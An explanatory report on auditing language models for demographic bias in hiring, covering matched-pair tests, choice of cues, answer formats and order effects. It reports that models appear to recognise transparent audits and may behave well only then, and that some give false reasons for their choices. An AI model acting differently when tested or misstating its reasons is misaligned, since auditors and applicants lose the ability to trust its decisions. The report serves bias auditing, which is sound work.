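# Implicit bias in language models that select candidates

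## What it means for a language model to favour one candidate over another

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests. Employers now use language models to read and compare job applications, and researchers test whether the models' choices depend on an applicant's sex, race or religion when the qualifications are equal. In a typical test, the researcher gives the model a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name at the top and the other with a woman's, and asks which candidate suits the job better. The researcher then swaps the names and asks again in a new conversation.

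Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 large language models ("LLMs") this way across 70 professions. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The two CVs in a pair differed in content, but each carried the man's name once and the woman's name once. A model that went by content alone would therefore pick the same CV both times, choosing one man and one woman. Over 30,690 valid answers, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. For every 100 pairs, there were about 14 more in which a model picked the woman both times than in which it picked the man both times. All 22 models picked women more often than men.

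The name in this experiment is a cue, which is any detail that identifies a candidate's group or lets the model infer it. Some cues are proxies, such as a language spoken or a club, which are associated with a group but don't name it. Two profiles that are identical except for the cue form a matched pair. In Rozado's test, a matched pair is one CV under a man's name and the same CV under a woman's. A forced choice is a request in which the model must name one candidate and may not declare a tie.

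### Language models and where employers use them

Every language model starts out as a base model, trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. A base model can continue a text and do little else. If asked which of two candidates to interview, it may well write a third candidate's profile, because documents of that kind often continue that way. Developers then train the model further, on examples of requests with good answers and on human judgements of which answer is better, until it follows instructions and keeps to norms such as not insulting people. The result is a post-trained model, the kind employers normally encounter in products. Some models, called vision-language models, also accept images, such as a candidate's photograph.

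A model can acquire a preference between candidates during pretraining or post-training. The pretraining text is full of stereotypes, and post-training can suppress them, leave them alone or add new preferences. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) therefore compares the base and post-trained versions of ten models on the same interview decisions.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, a 2026 position paper, lists candidate evaluation, job matching, applicant ranking and skill assessment among the uses of these models, both by individual recruiters making ad hoc decisions and in automated recruitment pipelines. The simplest task is screening. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, simulated it by telling models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to one applicant at a time, where "yes" meant a phone interview. Other systems score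 each applicant, and an employer can use the scores to rank the applicants and shortlist the top few.

When a model scores candidates, a small difference in scores can change who passes a cut-off. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men about 0.3 points out of 100 lower than white men with equal qualifications. The researchers estimate that if an employer passes on everyone who scores at least 80, this difference lowers a Black man's chance of going forward by 1.4 percentage points.

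Estimates of how many employers use AI to screen candidates vary widely. Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members by a company that sells résumé-writing tools, found that 87% used AI somewhere in recruitment. Screening résumés was the most common use, at 58%. Stealth Agents reports that the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, found lower figures in 2025: 43% of organisations used AI in any personnel work, and 44% of those that used it for recruiting had it screen résumés. If both percentages describe the same sample, fewer than one organisation in five screened résumés with AI. In the EU, only 20% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's official data portal.

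The surveys probably differ partly because they ask different people, since hiring managers cluster in firms that hire a lot. All of the figures also count every kind of AI, so the share using language models must be lower, though it is unclear by how much. Most employers say that people stay involved. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, in CPA Practice Advisor, reports another Resume Genius survey from 2026, in which 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Gao and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

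### The correspondence audit

Economists developed ways to detect this kind of preference in human employers long before language models assessed CVs. Ordinary employment data can't isolate it, because if Black applicants get fewer interviews, the employer may be reacting to race or to something in the application that the researcher never saw. Earlier investigators sent matched pairs of actors to real job interviews, which helped, but two actors never match completely, and they know what the study is about. A correspondence audit instead submits written applications that are identical except for one cue and compares the responses.

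Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) is the classic example. They sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They also asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not reliably associate with the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome. Most advertisements got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a name like Emily Walsh and the other a name like Lakisha Washington.

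Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points means that white-named applicants received about 50% more callbacks, roughly the increase that eight more years of experience would have brought. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-named applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-named applicants. About 88% of the advertisements showed no difference in treatment, mostly because the employer called nobody, so a researcher who tried only fifty advertisements could easily have seen no gap.

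In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 108 large US companies. They aimed for 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent each job up to four pairs of applications, each pair with one white-named and one Black-named applicant. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named applicants.

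Companies varied widely around the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. There was no significant average gap between men and women, because companies that favoured men roughly offset those that favoured women. Anyone who tests a language model across many occupations, or tests several models, can miss similar variation by reporting only the overall mean.

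Random assignment of names lets these researchers say that the name caused the gap. Each résumé $i$ has two possible responses: $Y_i(W)$, which is 1 if the employer calls back when the résumé carries a white-sounding name and 0 if not, and $Y_i(B)$, the same for a Black-sounding name. The effect of the name on that résumé is $Y_i(W) - Y_i(B)$. Nobody can observe both responses, because an employer who receives the same résumé under two names will notice. But if names are assigned at random, the two groups of résumés will be the same on average in experience, schooling, layout and everything else, including what the researchers didn't record. The difference between the two callback rates then estimates the average effect of the name, with a sampling error that shrinks as the number of applications grows.

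A language model makes this easier because it retains nothing from one separate request to the next. Gao and colleagues showed each model the white-named and Black-named versions of each profile and turned off the randomness in its answers, so they could observe $Y_i(W)$ and $Y_i(B)$ directly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model they tried, changing the name changed the answer in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Only the white-named version got a "yes" in 953 of these, and only the Black-named version did in the other 443. The model's callback gap is the difference between these counts, 510 pairs, as a share of all pairs, or 2.12%.

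These studies show an effect of names, but attributing it to race takes a further argument, because a name might also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relation to callbacks. Kline and colleagues could detect no difference between individual first names of the same race and sex, which supports the view that employers were responding to the group. Bertrand and Mullainathan also concede that they measured callbacks rather than job offers, and could not say how many offers applicants lost by getting fewer interviews.

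### Implicit bias, stated preference and revealed preference

Psychologists call a bias explicit when it is conscious and direct, and implicit when it is unconscious and indirect. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of language models that borrows the distinction, illustrates explicit bias with a recruiter who rejects an applicant on learning the applicant's religion. Someone who hears the word "nurse" and reflexively pictures a woman is showing implicit bias.

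In this report, a language model has an implicit bias if its choices depend on group membership but this dependence does not appear in its answers when someone asks about it or in the reasons it gives. This definition makes no claim about an unconscious mind. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) express the same reservation about their own indirect measurements and about measurements of people.

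Finding implicit bias in this sense requires measuring both a model's stated preference and its revealed preference. The stated preference is its answer when asked whether an attribute should count, or which group it favours. The revealed preference is the pattern in its choices over many matched comparisons. A single choice of Emily over Greg is almost no evidence of a revealed preference, since it could result from the content of the CVs, chance, or an order effect, which is a tendency to pick a candidate because of their position in the list.

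People's stated and revealed preferences can also differ. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers who advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers treated applicants with Black-sounding names no better than other employers did. Bai and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's GPT-4, which overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people but tended to choose Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop. Rozado's 56.9% figure alone shows only a revealed preference. To call it implicit bias, we would also need to know that the models deny favouring women or leave gender out when they explain their choices.

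### Association, choice and outcome

People use the word "bias" for several findings that need different evidence. One is a stereotyped association, which links a group to an idea without involving a candidate. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write "black" or "white" after each of sixteen words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "lovely" and "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. This is a reason to suspect bias in the model's hiring decisions, but it is weak evidence about what they will be, because a CV and a job description give the model much more information.

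Correspondence audits, such as Rozado's experiment, detect whether a selector favours one of two equal candidates. They compare two versions of one application, so it does not matter who actually applies for such jobs.

Comparing selection rates shows whether outcomes in a real applicant pool are unequal. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the employer or the model chooses or advances to the next stage. Dividing it by the rate of the most selected group gives the selection ratio, or impact ratio. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had models score about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job, after removing names and other personal details, and counted a score at or above the median as selection. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American or Alaska Native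 candidates, a ratio of 0.774. American regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. (The researchers work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own product did better in the comparison.) GPT-4o could not have reacted to names, but it may have picked up proxies left in the text, or the candidates may have differed in relevant experience. Selection rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

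So a model could treat both candidates in every matched pair identically and still select two groups at very different rates. If a model prefers one group's names but also prefers longer CVs, and that group's CVs happen to be shorter, the two effects may offset each other and produce equal selection rates, even though the name still changes the outcome in individual cases. American employment law makes a similar distinction. An employer who lets an applicant's perceived race or sex influence a decision engages in disparate treatment, whatever the motive, as Kline and colleagues explain. Disparate impact occurs when a practice targets no protected group but still falls harder on one. In 2019 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a trucking company for disparate impact over a physical abilities test that allegedly screened out women.

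## Signalling who the candidates are

Each profile in a matched pair has to signal the candidate's group to the model. It can state the group in a label, use a name that suggests it, mention a proxy such as a language, club, school or voluntary work, or include a photograph. The choice affects the result because a model may react to one cue for a group and ignore another, or react to the two in opposite directions.

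Suppose an employer is testing whether a model treats Muslim and Christian applicants alike. Every version of the profile begins: "Accountant with six years' experience at two mid-sized firms. Prepares monthly accounts and has led three year-end audits." The employer then adds one cue that signals the applicant's religion. Each possible cue has a confound, something else that changes along with the group and could explain the result.

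| Kind of cue | Muslim version | Christian version | Confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Religion: Muslim" | "Religion: Christian" | The line is odd on a CV and may reveal that this is a test of bias |
| Name | Mohammed Rahman | Matthew Robinson | Ethnicity, nationality and class |
| Cultural marker | "Volunteer steward at Friday prayers" | "Volunteer steward at Sunday services" | How devout the candidate is, and whether he can work on Friday afternoons |
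| Photograph | A man in a prayer cap | The same man bareheaded | Formality of dress; the bareheaded man also shows no religion at all |

If a model prefers Matthew Robinson to Mohammed Rahman, the tester must rule out other explanations before attributing the preference to religion. Testing several cues helps, because a preference that appears with all of them is hard to explain by something specific to one cue, such as being unavailable on Friday afternoons.

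### Labels, names and photographs

A label isolates the group better than any other cue because it changes only one word and models usually recognize it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models requests for advice and had them infer each user's race, with "unknown" as a possible answer. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black more than 99% of the time. When the prompt gave only a first name typical of Black Americans, Llama 3.1 did so in 5–11% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9–36%, depending on the list of names.

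Few applicants write their race or religion on a CV, so a model may react to how unusual an explicit label is. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), GPT-5.2 and a Claude model never gave a usable answer when asked to choose between a younger and an older candidate. The Claude model refused 83% of the time and hedged the rest of the time. Yet both models readily chose between candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds. We can infer little from the refusals about how these models would treat a CV that reveals age through a graduation date.

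Names are more realistic, since nearly every application has one, but they carry more information than the tester wants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, points out that a name can suggest class, region and when a family immigrated, as well as race. Within a racial group, people find names chosen by less educated mothers more racially distinctive than those chosen by highly educated mothers. A researcher who picks the most recognisably Black names will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a less educated family.

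Names also go in and out of fashion, so Doris sounds older than Chloe. *ImplicitBBQ* notes that names don't signal age or class consistently enough to test for either, but a name can still distort a test of another trait by suggesting age. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), an early study of 70 kinds of decision, stated the person's age even in the version that used names to suggest race and gender. Some names are ambiguous. Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's name in French, and Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

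Population records can reduce this ambiguity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) took names from North Carolina's voter registrations and used a name for a group only if 90% of the people with that name belonged to the group. If researchers choose names carefully, which list they use seems to matter little. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists with almost no names in common, and the models' answers shifted in nearly the same way for each (a correlation of about 0.99).

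Two applications that are identical except for the applicant's name look artificial when shown together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. The models nearly always recognised an audit when its design was transparent, and they declared a tie whenever the content was identical, whether the remaining difference was race or a hobby. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. The models may be indifferent to names, or they may behave well when they recognise an audit. Showing the model one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues did, makes the audit harder to recognise.

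Photographs have the same problem as names, but worse. Two real people differ in age, attractiveness, expression, clothes and lighting, so a pair of ordinary portraits can hardly isolate the effect of one trait. Editing one portrait, or generating two versions of it, keeps more of these constant but can leave artifacts in the image. Applicants routinely attach photographs in some countries and almost never in others, so the realism of a test with photographs depends on the country. Vision-language models respond to candidates' faces, as a later section describes.

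### The same group under a label and under a name

An early experiment shows how much the choice between a racial label and a name can matter. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Bias Towards Medical Professionals in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Large to rank invented applicants for residencies, the hospital posts in which American doctors train as specialists. Each model ranked five résumés at a time for one of twelve specialties. In one version the résumé stated the applicant's race and hid the name, and in another it hid the race and gave a surname that suggested it. With four racial groups in equal numbers, a model whose rankings did not depend on race would put each group first about 25% of the time.

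When the résumé stated race, GPT-4 had a statistically significant racial preference in five specialties, mostly in favour of Black and Hispanic applicants. When only the surname suggested race, these preferences disappeared and a new one appeared in orthopaedics, but one significant result in twelve tests is about what chance would produce. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for Asian applicants mostly shrank. In anaesthesiology, it put an Asian applicant first 48.3% of the time when race was stated and 34.1% with surnames only. In paediatrics, the figure fell only slightly, from 43.7% to 41.2%.

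In radiology, however, Mistral Large put Asian applicants first 22.9% of the time when their race was stated and 29.6% of the time when surnames signalled it, so the preference appeared with the weaker cue. The study's significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers repeated each request five times and counted every repetition as a separate decision, although a model will often give the same answer to the same question.

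Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, made the same swap for nationality. They used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. One question describes two finalists for a job, an Italian and an African, and asks which of them had been arrested over links to organised crime. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers replaced each nationality with one of ten typical first names and computed a bias score, which is 0 if the model's answers lean neither towards nor away from the stereotype and 1 if they always follow it.

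The score fell in all six models. GPT-4o's went from 0.035 to 0.006 and Claude Haiku's from 0.290 to 0.091. Claude Haiku still guessed when it should have answered "unknown" in 59% of cases, compared with 62% before the swap, but its guesses followed the stereotypes less often. We should expect this if the model often couldn't work out the nationality. Pelosio and colleagues point out that Mohammed is now one of the most frequently registered names in the UK. The gap can therefore shrink because names are a weaker cue, even if the model treats the group the same way. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) also found that the net bias in decisions fell for most models when names replaced labels.

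### Cultural markers

Details of a person's life can expose bias that labels and names do not. *ImplicitBBQ* adapts the BBQ questions by describing two people through their habits or appearance. In its opening example, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when the text called someone a Muslim or named him Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the text described "a person who prays five times a day".

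The full test shows that this was not an isolated case. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, were asked questions that the text did not give enough information to answer. They correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time when the text stated the group or gave a name, but only 27% of the time when it used cultural and physical cues. Their average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Three closed models also guessed more with these cues, but their guesses were much less stereotyped. GPT-5-mini's correct answers, for example, fell from 89% to 42%, while its bias score went from 0.12 to 0.09. Irrelevant details, such as owning a blue pen, led to almost no guessing in the open-weight models, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the guessing.

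The researchers drew 140 possible cues from a database of everyday associations, asked 110 people which group each one suggested, and kept the 60 on which people agreed. No cue for race met this standard. But a cue such as praying five times a day describes an observant Muslim, so a model's answer may partly reflect associations with devout people in its training text.

The difference probably arises because post-training teaches models to be careful around group labels and the names that often stand in for them, but this caution doesn't extend to every detail that reveals a group. But these questions, like word associations, are only weak evidence about decisions on full CVs.

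In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested cultural markers on résumés. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each, with no name and a few plausible weaknesses. They then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman. A Malay man's section might list Malay, the martial art silat and stewarding at a mosque, while a Chinese man's might list Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers. For each job, they made five versions for each of the eight groups and kept one résumé without the section, which gave 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in all. Eighteen models judged them in two settings.

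In the first setting, the model compared each marked résumé with the unmarked one for the same job, in both orders, and could declare a tie. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a model unaffected by the markers would give every group a win rate of 0.5. The average win rates, with men and women combined, were as follows.

| Type of occupation | Chinese | White | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
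| Mostly men | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Mostly women | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Balanced | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |

Every group beat the unmarked résumé, probably because an extra section makes a résumé look fuller. The evidence of bias is the difference between groups, which is modest but recurs across models. Within a single model, the best and worst groups were 6.5 percentage points apart on average. Across the models, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32 out of eight, while Indian candidates were near the bottom at about 6.6.

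In the second setting, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100. Tan and colleagues counted how often at least one of a group's résumés got the highest score for its job. If the markers made no difference, all 41 résumés would tie and every group would reach the top score for every job. On average, a group reached it for only about 30% of jobs, so irrelevant details affected the scores a great deal. The average gap between the best and worst groups was again small, at 6.3 points. Chinese men ranked highest and Malay women lowest. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, whereas in the head-to-head comparisons Indian and Malay women ranked above the men.

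Tan and colleagues also tried asking the models for two or three sentences of reasons before the verdict or score. This evidently doesn't remove the bias, since the average gap between groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. The rise is only weak evidence that giving reasons makes bias worse, because the gap shrank in about as many models as it grew in (nine and nine in the comparisons, eight and ten in the scoring).

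The markers may also reflect a candidate's skills. A robotics club may help an engineer, and many employers deliberately consider a candidate's school, another common marker. To address this, the researchers ran four of the models on résumés that differed only in the line listing languages. All four selected the version with Mandarin most often, but the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 13.3 points in GPT-5-mini to 0.8 in Mistral Small. Languages can also be relevant skills, however. No job description asked for a language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so a model could reasonably treat Mandarin as useful with customers. The white candidates also listed three languages each, while most others listed two.

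### From recognising a group to acting on it

Tan and colleagues also tested how well the models could identify each candidate's ethnicity and gender. On a scale where 1 means no mistakes, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity, and the candidates' languages alone were enough to identify it. Identifying gender depended on activities, volunteering and hobbies. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore did about as well as the models, so the markers were obvious to people too.

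Tan and colleagues removed the markers in a fixed order with languages last, so they never tested whether deleting only the languages would hide ethnicity. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and made 31 versions of each by changing a passage about community work and interests. The passage either contained no marker or suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background at one of three levels of obviousness.

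Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time, even though they could answer "cannot determine". All nine were always right about the passages with the most obvious markers. Accuracy on the passages with the subtlest markers ranged from 8.6% for the worst model to 69% for the best. A tester who used only obvious markers would therefore conclude that all nine models are equally good at detecting ethnicity.

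Yet Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on screening. Most models shortlisted everyone, so no gap could appear. The scores are more informative, and any general difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. In head-to-head comparisons, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when ties were allowed. When ties were forbidden, the models strongly favoured the first résumé, and minority candidates' selection ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the warning level of 0.8. Chen and Xiao call this ratio an artefact of the forced choice. A forced choice can't explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties. The two studies used different models, countries and markers, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

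Recognising a group and acting on it are separate quantities. For two groups $g$ and $h$, recognition is

$$P(\text{model guesses } g \mid \text{cue for } g),$$

and the effect on selection is

$$P(\text{select} \mid \text{cue for } g) - P(\text{select} \mid \text{cue for } h).$$

A model can correctly identify every candidate's sex without sex affecting its selections. Similarly, a human recruiter usually knows an applicant's sex from the name and may still ignore it.

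Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, measured both quantities using Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite family. Eight models divided 100 points of probability among possible schools or universities for a person with a given surname. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common ones, and the difference for Gemini 3.6 Flash was 62 points. Because elite surnames are also rarer, the study included rare surnames without elite associations for comparison. All eight models still linked the elite surnames to higher status.

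The models then scored identical profiles under different surnames for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid. In five of the eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Models with stronger associations did not clearly show larger effects on decisions (correlation 0.2), but eight models are too few to be sure.

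A model's answers can also change with a user's dialect when the model does not infer the user's race. Tonneau and colleagues rewrote some requests in African American English. The model OLMo 2 never inferred from this that the user was Black, but its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. The wording may have changed the answers, for instance by making the request simpler to read. A system that gives worse results to people who write in a dialect harms them whether or not it has inferred their race.

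Asking a model to guess a candidate's group is still a useful check. If it can't, finding no gap doesn't show that it would treat the group fairly if the cue were clearer. The tester should ask in a separate conversation, since the question draws attention to the group.

### Using several cues

Tonneau and colleagues give the best estimate of how far a single cue can mislead, although they studied advice about health, pay and the law rather than candidate selection. A model's answers to these questions should not depend on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled each group by name, dialect, earlier conversation or label in 14.8 million prompts. Shifts in a model's answers correlated more strongly between Black and white users signalled by the same cue (about 0.98) than between users of the same race signalled by different cues (about 0.66).

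The direction of the racial gap also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users got higher or more favourable answers than white users with one cue, and the opposite happened with another. If the direction found with most cues is taken as correct, a test using a single cue would have got it wrong 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. With so many prompts, even tiny reversals count, and most gaps were close to zero when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation. But two testers could still publish contradictory findings about the same model if one used only dialect and the other only names.

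Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really give, and reporting the result for each one separately. Averaging the results could cancel out opposite effects. For an employer, the most important cue is the one that reaches the model. If the employer's software deletes names before the model sees a CV, a test based on names is weak evidence of how the model will decide, and the tester should vary the languages, clubs and voluntary work that remain.

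## Asking for a choice and measuring the gap

The same model can look biased or neutral depending on what a tester asks it about two profiles that differ only in a cue. The 22 models Rozado tested picked the woman in 56.9% of forced choices between two CVs. When the models scored each CV alone from 1 to 10, women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, according to *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), the first report on the experiment. This tiny gap was statistically significant for all the models together, but no single model's gap was significant after correction for the number of tests.

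### Five formats

| Format | The model's answer | Result without bias | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A number for one candidate | Equal average scores | A point means different things in different models |
| Pass or fail | "Yes" or "no" to one candidate | Equal pass rates | Misses a preference too small to move anyone across the line |
| Forced choice | One of two candidates | Each group wins 50% | Equal candidates still need a winner, often the one in a favoured position |
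| Pair with a tie allowed | One of two candidates, or a tie | Equal wins and many ties | A weak preference can disappear into the ties |
| Slate | One candidate from a list, or a ranking | Each of four equal candidates wins 25% | Order effects are harder to cancel out |

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared these formats by changing candidates' qualifications instead of their group. For each of 14 jobs in India, they started with a résumé that met the basic requirements, then removed up to three required qualifications to make weaker versions and added up to three preferred ones to make stronger versions. When three qualifications changed, scores out of 100 from four open-weight models moved in the right direction most reliably. Ratings from 1 to 5 came next, and pass-or-fail decisions were the least sensitive.

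For a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without the three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with the three preferred ones, but the model passed all three versions every time. A pass-or-fail test for this job would probably not have detected a 12-point preference for one group.

Scores are hard to compare between models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated the résumés a model passed from those it failed was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same five-point gap can therefore matter more in one model than in another. Reporting the spread of each model's scores alongside the gap helps.

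Models differ in how well they use the option to declare a tie between equal candidates. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, let nine models decline to choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Some models gave false reasons for choosing, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same.

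Models also declared ties when one candidate was better. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the stronger one in 83% or 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. The typical model in the study made 93% of its errors by refusing to choose, rather than by choosing the weaker candidate. Ties can hide a slight preference for a group in the same way that they hide a real difference in qualifications. A tester who counts each tie as half a win, as Tan and colleagues did, should also report the number of ties.

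### Why a forced choice magnifies a small preference

Suppose a model compares two identical CVs and gives candidate X half a point more out of 100 than candidate Y. If its scores never varied, X would win every forced choice, since any difference breaks a tie. In practice, scores vary a little from one reading to the next. Let $\delta$ be the preference for X and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of this random variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, then

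$$P(\text{X wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both scores vary. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.4$, X wins 60% of the time.

Now suppose the employer uses the same model to pass everyone above a cut-off. Applicants vary in quality, their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half of the applicants from Y's group pass. The extra half point changes the result only for applicants from X's group who would otherwise fall just short, so it raises that group's pass rate from 50% to 52%.

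The preference is half a point in both cases. In the forced choice, the CVs are matched on qualifications, so the only other influence on the result is random variation of 1.4 points. In the pass-or-fail test, the half point is small compared with the differences between applicants, which are about 10 points. When the model chooses among four equal candidates and X's odds against each rival stay at 60 to 40, it picks X 33% of the time and each rival 22%.

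A forced choice is therefore a sensitive way to detect a preference, but it can greatly overstate the preference's effect when an employer screens applicants one at a time. If the employer asks the model to choose between two finalists, the 60% is the relevant figure.

This probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of the difference between Rozado's two results. Presenting a man and a woman side by side may also make sex more salient to the model, or lead it to use sex as a tie-breaker. The scores can't show whether either happens, because a scale from 1 to 10 is too coarse to show small preferences.

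### Rozado's two studies

In Rozado's forced choices, the order in which the candidates were listed influenced the models more than the candidates' sex did, though both were irrelevant. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one of the 22 models significantly favoured the first candidate, and the other, a Gemini model, favoured the second.

The name swap put each sex first in half of the requests, so the order effect cancels out of the 56.9%. We can calculate from the two totals that the models picked the woman about 70% of the time when she came first and 43% when she came second. A tester who always listed the woman second would have concluded that the models prefer men.

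When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, the models picked Candidate A 52.3% of the time. The models couldn't see who was a man, so they were slightly favoring the label itself. When Rozado alternated the labels between the sexes, men and women won equally often, which supports the view that the names caused the original gap. Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender raised the women's share from 56.9% to 58.9%. When only one of the two candidates had pronouns such as "she/her" after the name, the models picked that candidate 53.0% of the time, whether a man or a woman.

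In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) extended the method to 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. Being selected was good for the person in half of the decisions, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and bad in the rest, such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest. Each pair again appeared twice, with the sexes swapped the second time.

In the favourable decisions, the models selected women 56.4% of the time, or 54.1% when only names indicated gender. If the models favoured women in general, we would expect them to pick men for unfavourable outcomes about as often as they picked women for favourable ones. They picked men only 51.3% of the time. Of the twelve unfavourable scenarios, only a relationship dispute had a significant gap by itself, with the models more likely to blame the man.

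The order effect followed the same pattern. Models chose the first-listed candidate in 57.2% of the favourable decisions, but this preference was much smaller or absent in the unfavourable ones. Models may weigh the content more carefully when they choose someone to harm, and so be less influenced by irrelevant details. But the two sets of decisions also used different documents, which could explain the difference. An employer who asks a model whom to reject should at least test that question, rather than assume the answers will mirror those about whom to hire.

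### Order effects and preferences for individual names

Order effects can change with the quality of the candidates. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, had three small, older models compare résumés for four professions at four levels of quality. The models tended to pick the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weak. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first résumé only at the top level, and Llama 3 8B did so at the top two. A tester therefore can't measure the first résumé's advantage once and subtract it from every result.

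The direction of the order effect also varies between models. All four models in Roy and colleagues' study picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest demographic effect they measured in the rankings, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error.

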